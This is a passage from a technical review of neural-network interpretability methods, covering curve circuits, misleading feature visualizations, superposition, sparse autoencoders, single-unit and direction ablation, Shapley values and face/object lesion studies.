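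The reading is also incomplete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights. The 5 by 5 grids are approximations, since they combine the weights of two successive steps and omit the nonlinear function between them.

The team followed the connections back to the pixels. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, summarises the result as a sequence of unit families. Striped edge filters feed crude line detectors, these feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and those feed the curve detectors in 3b. Within a family, the units are approximately rotated copies of one another and their weights rotate with them, so explaining one unit largely explains the rest. This made it feasible to explain a circuit (a group of connected units and the weights between them) that has about 50,000 weights.

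As a final test, the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to implement the algorithm they had described, then showed the artificial and natural curve units the same drawings. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture. This shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the tuning. A different set of weights might produce it too, so the case that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm depends on the researchers' reading of its weights.

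According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the team also inserted its copy into a model. This is a harder test than matching responses to drawings, because later layers have to use the copy's output on photographs, where colour and texture vary. An informative test would compare the network's accuracy with its own curve units, with the copy, and with neither.

### Why preferred images and top examples can mislead

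Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be completely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They built what they call a fooling circuit into InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the noise and synthetic images that occur during visualization. They then wired up a new unit A as follows, where k is a large constant and f again turns negative sums into zero:

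$$B = f(D - kE), \qquad C = f\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent on it produces an image of a doughnut. Replacing every unit in the last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

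Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on visualizations usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added components that stay at zero for every photograph and switch on only at these extreme activations. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

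Cammarata and colleagues studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified copy. They synthesised a picture for each category unit in the last layer, fed it into the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthesised pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a picture made for the cat unit resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

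This is a serious problem for visualizations of the last layer. Its implications for the curve units are less clear, since the test did not cover them and they are only a few layers from the pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Suppose that a researcher knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those activations are. The researcher uses a rule D to predict the activation for every other image. For any rule and any unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with the same two images and the same two extremes for which

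$$\max_x \left|f'(x) - D(x)\right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Guessing the midpoint for every image never does worse than this, so the two extreme images guarantee nothing about a unit's other responses beyond their range. Two units can share both extreme images while one stays near its minimum for almost every other image and the other stays near its maximum. The result holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and even for functions that can only rise as each input rises.

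The theorem concerns what the pictures can guarantee, and trained units may behave much better than the worst function that fits them. A researcher has to show that a unit does so by testing it on other images, as the curve team did. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining the visualizations with dataset examples.

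Dataset examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a neuron in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that activated the neuron most seemed to share a clear theme, but the top sentences from a different dataset suggested a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to a broad mixture of properties, its top sentences might all be about music in a collection of encyclopaedia articles and all about prices in a collection of customer questions. A researcher with only one collection would see a consistent pattern and have no reason to doubt it.

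They recommend using several datasets. The curve team took all its photographs from ImageNet, but its drawings did not come from a dataset, and it sampled more than the top examples.

### Several features in one unit

Some units have no single description. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues visualized the unit and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that all three share. They call such a unit polysemantic.

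They suspect that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. A small invented example has two units, u₁ and u₂, and three features. A cat activates u₁, a dog activates u₂ and a car activates both, so cats and cars share u₁. The next layer can recover all three features with weighted sums and the function f:

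| In the image | u₁ | u₂ | cat = f(u₁ − u₂) | dog = f(u₂ − u₁) | car = f(u₁ + u₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme fails only when a cat and a dog appear together, which the network misidentifies as a car. If that is rare, the network can use one fewer unit and make few errors. The saving grows with the size of the layer, because an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

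Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer 4c of InceptionV1 that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car signal is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs.

Superposition undermines the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to record from. In the example, u₁ responds to both cats and cars, and no unit is tuned to cars alone, although the network represents them well. Ablation results are also confusing, because setting u₁ to zero makes a car produce the pattern for a dog. The wiring is harder to read too, because a connection between two units with five meanings each corresponds to 25 possible connections between features.

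### Sparse autoencoder features

If features are spread over units, researchers can look for directions instead, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. It approximates the layer's activation vector x as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature for input x. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. There are usually many more features than units. Rabiza describes how, in 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A human evaluator who wasn't told which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

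In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the layers that Cammarata's team had studied. Gorton tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves. To avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described, Gorton also sampled photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those units' orientations, so the layer represents curves that could not be found by recording from one unit at a time.

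One of the double curve units, 3b:359, split mainly into two single curve features at different orientations and a third feature that was still a double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. The double feature shrank and the single ones grew. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the features a researcher finds depend on the penalty they choose.

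The choice of units to train the autoencoder on also matters. InceptionV1 divides 3b into parallel branches, and Gorton first trained the autoencoder only on the branch that contains the curve units. A later run on the whole layer produced no feature confined to that branch, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there.

Researchers can check the wiring between features in the same way as the wiring between units. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in AlexNet and two other convolutional networks, but called their evidence that the same features form across networks anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the comparison to a vision transformer, a very different architecture. There, line features feed a curve feature, which combines with further line features to form a detector for the upper half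 of a curve. Cammarata's team read the same sequence from lines to curves in InceptionV1's weights.

Sparse autoencoders do not settle what researchers should record from. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a layer's activity can be split into features in more than one way. Individual features may differ between separately trained autoencoders, but the subspaces they span together are more reproducible. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, feature or circuit as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives.

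## Removing single units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in three image classifiers and reported in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a unit's selectivity for one class of images was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed the network's performance. They warned that studies of highly selective units, including searches for a unit's preferred image, might therefore mislead. The dispute that followed was largely about how to measure the harm from ablation.

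### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure of preference from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the images of each class, took the class with the highest average (μ_max), and compared it with the average over all the other classes (μ_rest):

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

If a unit's average activation is 6 for dogs and 2 for all other classes, its class selectivity index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues treated each convolutional channel as one unit and averaged its activation over all positions in the image.

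A unit with a low index can still be informative. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a unit has an activation of 1 for five of them and 0 for the rest. Its μ_rest is 4/9, so its index is only 0.38, but its activation narrows the ten possible classes to five, which is one bit of information. A unit that is active for a single class has an index of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually inactive and inactivity rules out only one class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results. The index also doesn't depend on scale, so averages of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same index, 0.5, as averages of 6 and 2.

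### Ablation in networks that memorise

The three classifiers were a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To ablate a unit, Morcos and colleagues held its activation at zero, which did less damage in the CIFAR-10 networks than holding it at its average.

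Morcos and colleagues began with cumulative ablation, removing more and more units in random order and tracking the network's accuracy. They compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training images. To force memorisation, they shuffled some of the labels before training, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". Because a network can learn such labels only by memorising each image, they expected this to take up more of its capacity and make a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter. Accuracy on the training images did fall faster in the networks with shuffled labels, although the curves did not always follow the exact proportion of labels shuffled.

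The pattern also held for networks trained on unshuffled labels. Among 200 such networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images. Engineers might therefore use ablation to choose training settings without holding back test images, at least on simple datasets.

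Some of this robustness depends on the training method. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, which encourages redundant copies of the same information across units. Networks trained with dropout tolerated ablation up to about that fraction, but beyond it, those trained on shuffled labels failed much faster than the others. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made networks more robust and their units less selective.

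Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with the resulting rise in the network's error on test images. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network, so selectivity barely predicted how much a unit mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. In ResNet-50, too, selective channels were no more important than unselective ones.

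### Losses that overall accuracy hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing units affected accuracy on each class. They used networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

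A 23-point loss of accuracy on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Overall accuracy is therefore least sensitive to removing a unit when the loss is limited to very few classes, and units with a high selectivity index are likely to be of this kind. This dilution is a weaker explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, because each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the images.

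Zhou and colleagues summarised each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that its removal caused in any class. In conv5, this drop exceeded 10 points for more than half of the units and was as large as 50 points. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest drop well but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, did not predict the damage to overall accuracy well.

With 365 classes, at least one will usually lose accuracy even if an ablation changes only a few borderline decisions, so the largest loss in any class needs to be compared with a control. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. The random mixtures caused smaller maximum losses than the units did, so class information in this layer is at least partly aligned with individual units. The alignment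 is far from complete. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for every class, and it was right for only 38% of units, though that is far better than chance.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each class, they used training images to rank the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on that class. They then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

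| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort score is the average of the proportion of ski resorts that the network accepts and the proportion of other scenes that it rejects. If the network rejected nearly all other scenes both before and after, removing 20 units cut the share of ski resorts it recognised from about 63% to about 7%. Other classes showed the same pattern, and removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its score to 53.0% on average.

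The units' names describe them only loosely. Bau and colleagues compared the image areas where a unit was in the top 1% of its activations with the areas that a separate program had labelled with each of 1,825 visual concepts. They scored each concept by dividing the overlap between the two areas by the total area they covered, and named the unit after the concept with the highest score. Unit 150, the airplane detector, scored only 9%, but its peak activation still separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

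### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation can show whether a finished network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the network's average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

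A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each value, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. Reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity did far more harm, lowering accuracy to about 60% at α = 2 and about 30% at α = 5. Many units in these networks had become permanently inactive, but changing the nonlinear function to keep them active did not restore accuracy. A network modelled on VGG16 gave similar results.

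A network might avoid the penalty by moving its class signals from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by comparing networks with a measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. The penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so training had done more than redistribute the same signals. But in an accurate network, combinations of units in the last convolutional layer must still carry class information, because ResNet20 calculates its class scores as weighted sums of that layer's average activations.

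These results concern selectivity for classes in one ten-class dataset. Selectivity for simpler features may be different. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Ukita found that removing units with sharp orientation tuning did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones. Edges help a network recognise many classes, so losing an edge detector is more likely to affect overall accuracy.

### Carrying information and using it

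A linear decoder, or linear probe, is a classifier that researchers train to identify something, such as an image's class, from a weighted sum of activations. If the decoder succeeds, the units carry that information, but later layers may not use it.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared decoding with ablation in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For a given class, they divided the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and by average activation over all images. They defined selectivity as a unit's average activation for the class minus its average activation for other classes. They trained a decoder on each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

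Decoders worked best on groups of units that strongly preferred either the class or other classes. Yet removing the units that preferred other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. This makes sense if those units are nearly silent when the class appears. A decoder can use their silence to identify the class, but setting their activations to zero changes almost nothing. Removing them might harm recognition of the images that do activate them, which the score for this class does not measure.

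Removing a group of units did the most damage when the units were both selective and highly active. Removing one such group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases, whereas no group lowered it by more than 60 for juncos, a small bird. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks more groups mattered. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found weak effects because they ranked units by selectivity alone and so averaged over active and inactive ones. Part of the difference may come from the lesion itself, since replacing an activation of 20 with zero disturbs later layers more than replacing one of 0.2.

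These experiments leave intact Morcos and colleagues' central finding that a unit's selectivity index does not predict how much its removal will lower overall accuracy. Their suggestion that selective units might be unnecessary or harmful is only partly supported. In a trained network with hundreds of classes, removing a few well-chosen units can almost abolish recognition of one class, so the network does depend on them. But a network can learn CIFAR-10 about as well with much less class selectivity than it would normally develop, and forcing it to develop more than that normal level is harmful.

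### When either of two units is enough

Measuring each class separately still misses some units that a network uses. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found units that mattered for most classes, units that mattered for particular classes, and units whose removal made no difference. They also found redundancy, with several units carrying the same information. A unit whose removal makes no difference may therefore be useless or have a duplicate, and later layers can also compensate for its loss.

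Suppose that units A and B both detect wheels, and that the network recognises a car if at least one of them works. Let v be the network's score with only the listed units intact, so that v(A, B) = v(A) = v(B) = 1, and v(none) = 0. Removing A lowers the score by v(A, B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and removing B also lowers it by 0. Removing both lowers it by v(A, B) − v(none) = 1. A researcher who tests only single units would conclude that neither contributes to recognising cars.

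The Shapley value solves this by sharing out the joint effect. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. For a network, imagine removing all the units and restoring them one at a time in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement when it returns:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

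N is the set of all n units, and S is the set of units restored before unit i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. Two units, A and B, can be restored in two orders. If A is restored first, it adds v(A) − v(none) = 1. If A is restored after B, it adds v(A, B) − v(B) = 0. A's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = ½. B's value is also ½, so the two values add up to the whole score.

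However, the Shapley values are the same if the network needs both units:

| | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both units are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Shapley values alone therefore cannot show whether two units duplicate each other or depend on each other, so the single-lesion results, which can show this, are worth reporting too.

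The main practical problem is the number of lesions. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of intact units, or about 10¹⁵⁴ tests for the 512 units that Bau and colleagues studied. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. With 1,000 orders, 512 units would still require about 512,000 tests, each on a whole set of images. In the two-unit example, an estimate from 1,000 orders would have a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. Many units in a real layer may have values smaller than that.

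Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, developed a form of this method called Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis. They lesioned combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value separately for every element of the output. For a network that generates images, this produces a map of each unit's contribution to every pixel. They applied the method to networks ranging from small classifiers to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Mixtral contains alternative sub-networks called experts, and the analysis identified some that specialise in particular languages. Treating each expert as one unit keeps the number of combinations manageable in a model this large.

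Dixit and colleagues also found that regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, concentrated computation in a few hub units. Zhou and colleagues had found that two such techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, reduced the class information in individual units. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from removing single units, which is small when units are redundant.

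### Estimating importance without removing every unit

Researchers can use gradients to estimate units' effects with far fewer runs of the network than removing each unit in turn would require. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) define a unit's contribution by combining what drives the unit with how the unit affects the output. The simplest estimate multiplies the unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. By this estimate, a highly active unit contributes nothing if changing its activation slightly would leave the output unchanged, and its contribution is negative if increasing its activation slightly would lower the network's score for its answer.

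Redundancy defeats this estimate as well. Let a and b be the activations of the two wheel units and let the output be y = min(1, a + b). When both activations are 1, a slight change to either leaves y at 1, so both derivatives, and both contributions, are zero. Melander and colleagues mainly used a method called Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual values. If both activations rise together from 0 to 1, y increases only until each reaches ½. The contribution of a is

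$$a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}(ta,\,tb)\,dt = 1\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

This equals the Shapley value because the two units are interchangeable and their contributions must add up to the output. When units play different roles, the two methods can disagree.

Melander and colleagues calculated how much each channel in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top class score on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. It found groups of channels that act together, which they call modes. To test the modes, they chose the ones most correlated with a class and ablated the channels with the largest weights in them. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but barely affected others. When they kept only those channels, the network could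 accurately identify black widows but not other classes.

These results resemble those for ski resorts, but Melander and colleagues found the important group without first ablating every unit. Modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations. Melander and colleagues still had to ablate the channels suggested by the gradients to confirm that the network needed them.

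Estimating importance from the size of a network's weights takes even less computation. Engineers often compress networks by deleting the smallest weights, assuming they matter least. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted the damage from ablating it, both overall and in the worst-affected class. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for individual connections. They set one weight at a time to zero and compared the 10% of weights whose removal did the most damage with the largest 10%. On CIFAR-10, the two sets overlapped by only about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

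The low overlap is hard to interpret because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. If noise largely determines which removals seem most damaging, the overlap will be close to chance even if large weights are important.

Their tests on groups of weights gave clearer results. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. They also removed different bands of weights and retrained the rest. The ResNets recovered almost fully from the removal of most bands within the largest tenth, but not from the removal of a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Large weights are therefore important as a group, but a weight's size does not reliably show whether the network can compensate for its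 loss.

### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If several units carry the same feature, a researcher can remove it from all of them at once. Let x be the layer's activation vector and d a direction of length 1 that represents the feature. Direction ablation subtracts the part of x that lies along d:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot d)\,d$$

Suppose the two wheel units have activations x = (1, 1), and the direction to remove is d = (1, 1)/√2. Then x·d = √2, and subtracting the component along d gives x′ = x − (x·d)d = (0, 0), which removes the wheel signal. Setting only the first unit to zero leaves (0, 1), so later layers can still detect the wheel.

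In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared ablating single units with removing directions from a layer's output in a language model with 125 million parameters. Oskin had modified the model's feed-forward layers so that some units calculate explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Removing the direction that corresponds to a unit tracking sentence boundaries did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one. Oskin concluded that the model uses these features but stores them redundantly, so losing one unit has little effect.

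Those ratios look impressive partly because a random direction in the layer's 768-dimensional output usually captures very little of any one feature. The evidence also comes from a single, unusual language model. It is still compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that single units in AlexNet mattered more than random directions, because a unit can capture more of a feature than a random direction does and still capture only part of it.

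To ablate a direction, a researcher first has to find it, often with a linear decoder or a sparse autoencoder. Hayne and colleagues' results indicate that a decoder can succeed with signals the network does not use. The chosen direction may also overlap with other features, in which case removing it would damage several abilities at once, just as ablating a polysemantic unit does.

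## Lesions to face and object units

The lesions to ski resort units show that a network can depend on a few units to recognise one class, but not that it has a separate mechanism for that class. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients and look for double dissociations, often between faces and objects. Gerlach and Starrfelt (2024), in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, tested 21 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, and found their object recognition was within the normal range. However, ten people the same researchers had tested earlier had trouble with both. In 1997, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described the opposite case, a man who recognised faces normally but not objects.

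### One network trained on two tasks

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked whether a network would develop such a division without being designed to. Networks trained only on faces or only on objects were poor at recognising the other. They then trained a VGG16 on both tasks at once, identifying 1,714 people from photographs and sorting other photographs into 423 object categories. The design did not reserve any channels for either task.

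To look for a division, Dobs and colleagues ranked the channels in a layer by how much removing them harmed face recognition, and made a separate ranking for object recognition. They then removed the top 20% for one task and tested the network on both. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, this means removing about 102. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, report these accuracies for the same network:

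| Task | Chance | Intact network | Without the task's own top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.06% | 92.54% | 30.45% |
| Objects | 0.24% | 52.34% | 21.19% |

Face recognition accuracy fell by about 62 percentage points (Miao and Dobs give 59.8, which doesn't match the accuracies they report) and object recognition accuracy by about 31. Relative to starting accuracy, the losses are similar, at 67% for faces and 60% for objects.

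The researchers picked the channels that mattered most to the task used for the ranking, so a large loss on that task is unsurprising. Each lesion did much less harm to the other task, which is evidence for a division between face and object processing. This separation was strongest in the last convolutional layer. It was incomplete, since the network could still name the right person out of 1,714 almost a third of the time after the face lesion, so other channels must also carry information about faces.

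As a control, Dobs and colleagues replaced face recognition with other demanding tasks, recognising kinds of food and models of car. The networks again divided their channels between tasks, to varying degrees. Faces therefore don't need special status for a network to have separate channels for them.

### Finding face units with a localizer

Dobs and colleagues chose channels by how much damage removing them caused. Researchers who study human brains can't do this, so they usually find face areas with a localizer, a fixed set of contrasting images. They show a person in a scanner images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and select the places in the brain that respond more to faces than to the other images.

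Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied a localizer to an AlexNet trained without labels or any other information about categories. The training rewarded similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the elements of the output as independent of one another as possible. Every layer nevertheless contained units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or words than to the other categories. The units stayed selective for the same categories when the researchers switched from grey to colour photographs with more varied content.

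An untrained AlexNet also had units that passed the test, but fewer and weaker ones. In the first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences didn't carry over to the second set of images, so a researcher who used only one set could have mistaken accidental preferences for real ones.

Prince and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories using the network's last hidden layer. On average, the correct category was among its five best guesses for 61.5% of images. They then set all the face units in every layer to zero, tested the classifier again, and repeated this for the units of the other three categories.

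The face and scene lesions impaired different categories. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten categories it impaired most, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the loss on another, so the selection didn't inflate the 53.2-point drop. Across all 1,000 categories, the losses from the two lesions had a correlation of −0.21. Removing random groups of the same number of units did not produce meaningful differences between categories.

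ImageNet has no category for faces. The face lesion most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that people often appear with, such as seat belts and cradles. The word lesion impaired recognition of padlocks, wallets and, unexpectedly, insects. These results show that the two groups of units matter for different kinds of photograph, but the experiment did not test whether the network could tell faces apart.

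Removing a group of units tended to reduce accuracy most for the categories that had activated the group most. The average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57, much stronger than the correlation between selectivity and overall accuracy in the single-unit experiments of Morcos and colleagues. Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of similar units, which leaves fewer duplicates behind, and measured each category separately.

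### Different measures select different units

A localizer supplies the images, but the researcher still has to decide how strong a preference must be to count. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four common criteria on the network that Dobs and colleagues had trained. One was the ratio used in the class selectivity index, with a cut-off that requires roughly twice as much activation for faces as for other images. Another was d′, which divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread σ of the activations:

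$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{face}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

The remaining two were statistical tests of whether a unit prefers faces at all.

The criteria can disagree. Suppose a unit averages 2 for faces and 1 for other images, with a spread of 2. It passes the ratio test, but its d′ is 0.5, below Lado and Dobs's cut-off of 0.65. Suppose another unit averages 6 for faces and 5 for other images, with a spread of 1. Its d′ of 1 is above the cut-off, but it fails the ratio test because its ratio is 1.2, well below the required 2.

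In the real network, the ratio selected up to 20% of individual units in a layer as face units, while no other criterion selected more than 3%. When Lado and Dobs summarised each channel by a single value, d′ selected the most, up to 35%. None of the criteria predicted lesion damage well. The ratio matched the lesion ranking most closely, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29.

Yet when Lado and Dobs selected 96 channels by each of the four criteria and trained a decoder on each set to identify 100 people, the four decoders did about equally well. Many sets of channels therefore carry enough information to identify a face, whether or not the network relies on them.

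The choice of criterion seems to matter less for lesions to large groups. Prince and colleagues repeated their face lesion with units chosen by a two-to-one ratio instead of a statistical test, and the correlation between activation and damage was −0.61 with both criteria. "Face unit" is therefore a usable label for a population, but researchers making a claim about a particular unit should state which criterion it passed.

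### From crossed deficits to separate mechanisms

Researchers often take a double dissociation as proof that a brain or network has separate mechanisms for two tasks. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Lesion 1 harms face recognition more than lesion 2 does, and lesion 2 harms object recognition more than lesion 1 does.
2. This could not happen if both tasks depended on a single shared resource.
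3. The lesions therefore damaged at least two different things, and the tasks depend on them to different degrees.
4. These are separate mechanisms, one for faces and one for objects.

The claim about a single resource has a short proof. Let r be the amount of the resource that survives a lesion, and let f(r) and g(r) be the accuracies on faces and objects. Assume that neither accuracy falls when more of the resource survives. If lesion 1 leaves the network worse at faces, then

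$$f(r_1)<f(r_2)\;\Rightarrow\; r_1<r_2\;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1)\le g(r_2)$$

so lesion 1 must do at least as much harm to object recognition, which contradicts the observation. One task may be harder than the other, but this makes no difference to the proof, because f and g can have any shape as long as they never fall.

The weak point is inferring "separate mechanisms" from "different degrees". David Plaut's *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) gives a counter-example. Plaut lesioned a network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. Some of its connections led from spelling to meaning, and others "cleaned up" a rough meaning by pulling it towards the nearest correct one. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the network's reading of abstract words more than concrete words, while severe damage to the clean-up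 connections had the opposite effect. Yet every word used both sets of connections, and no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up.

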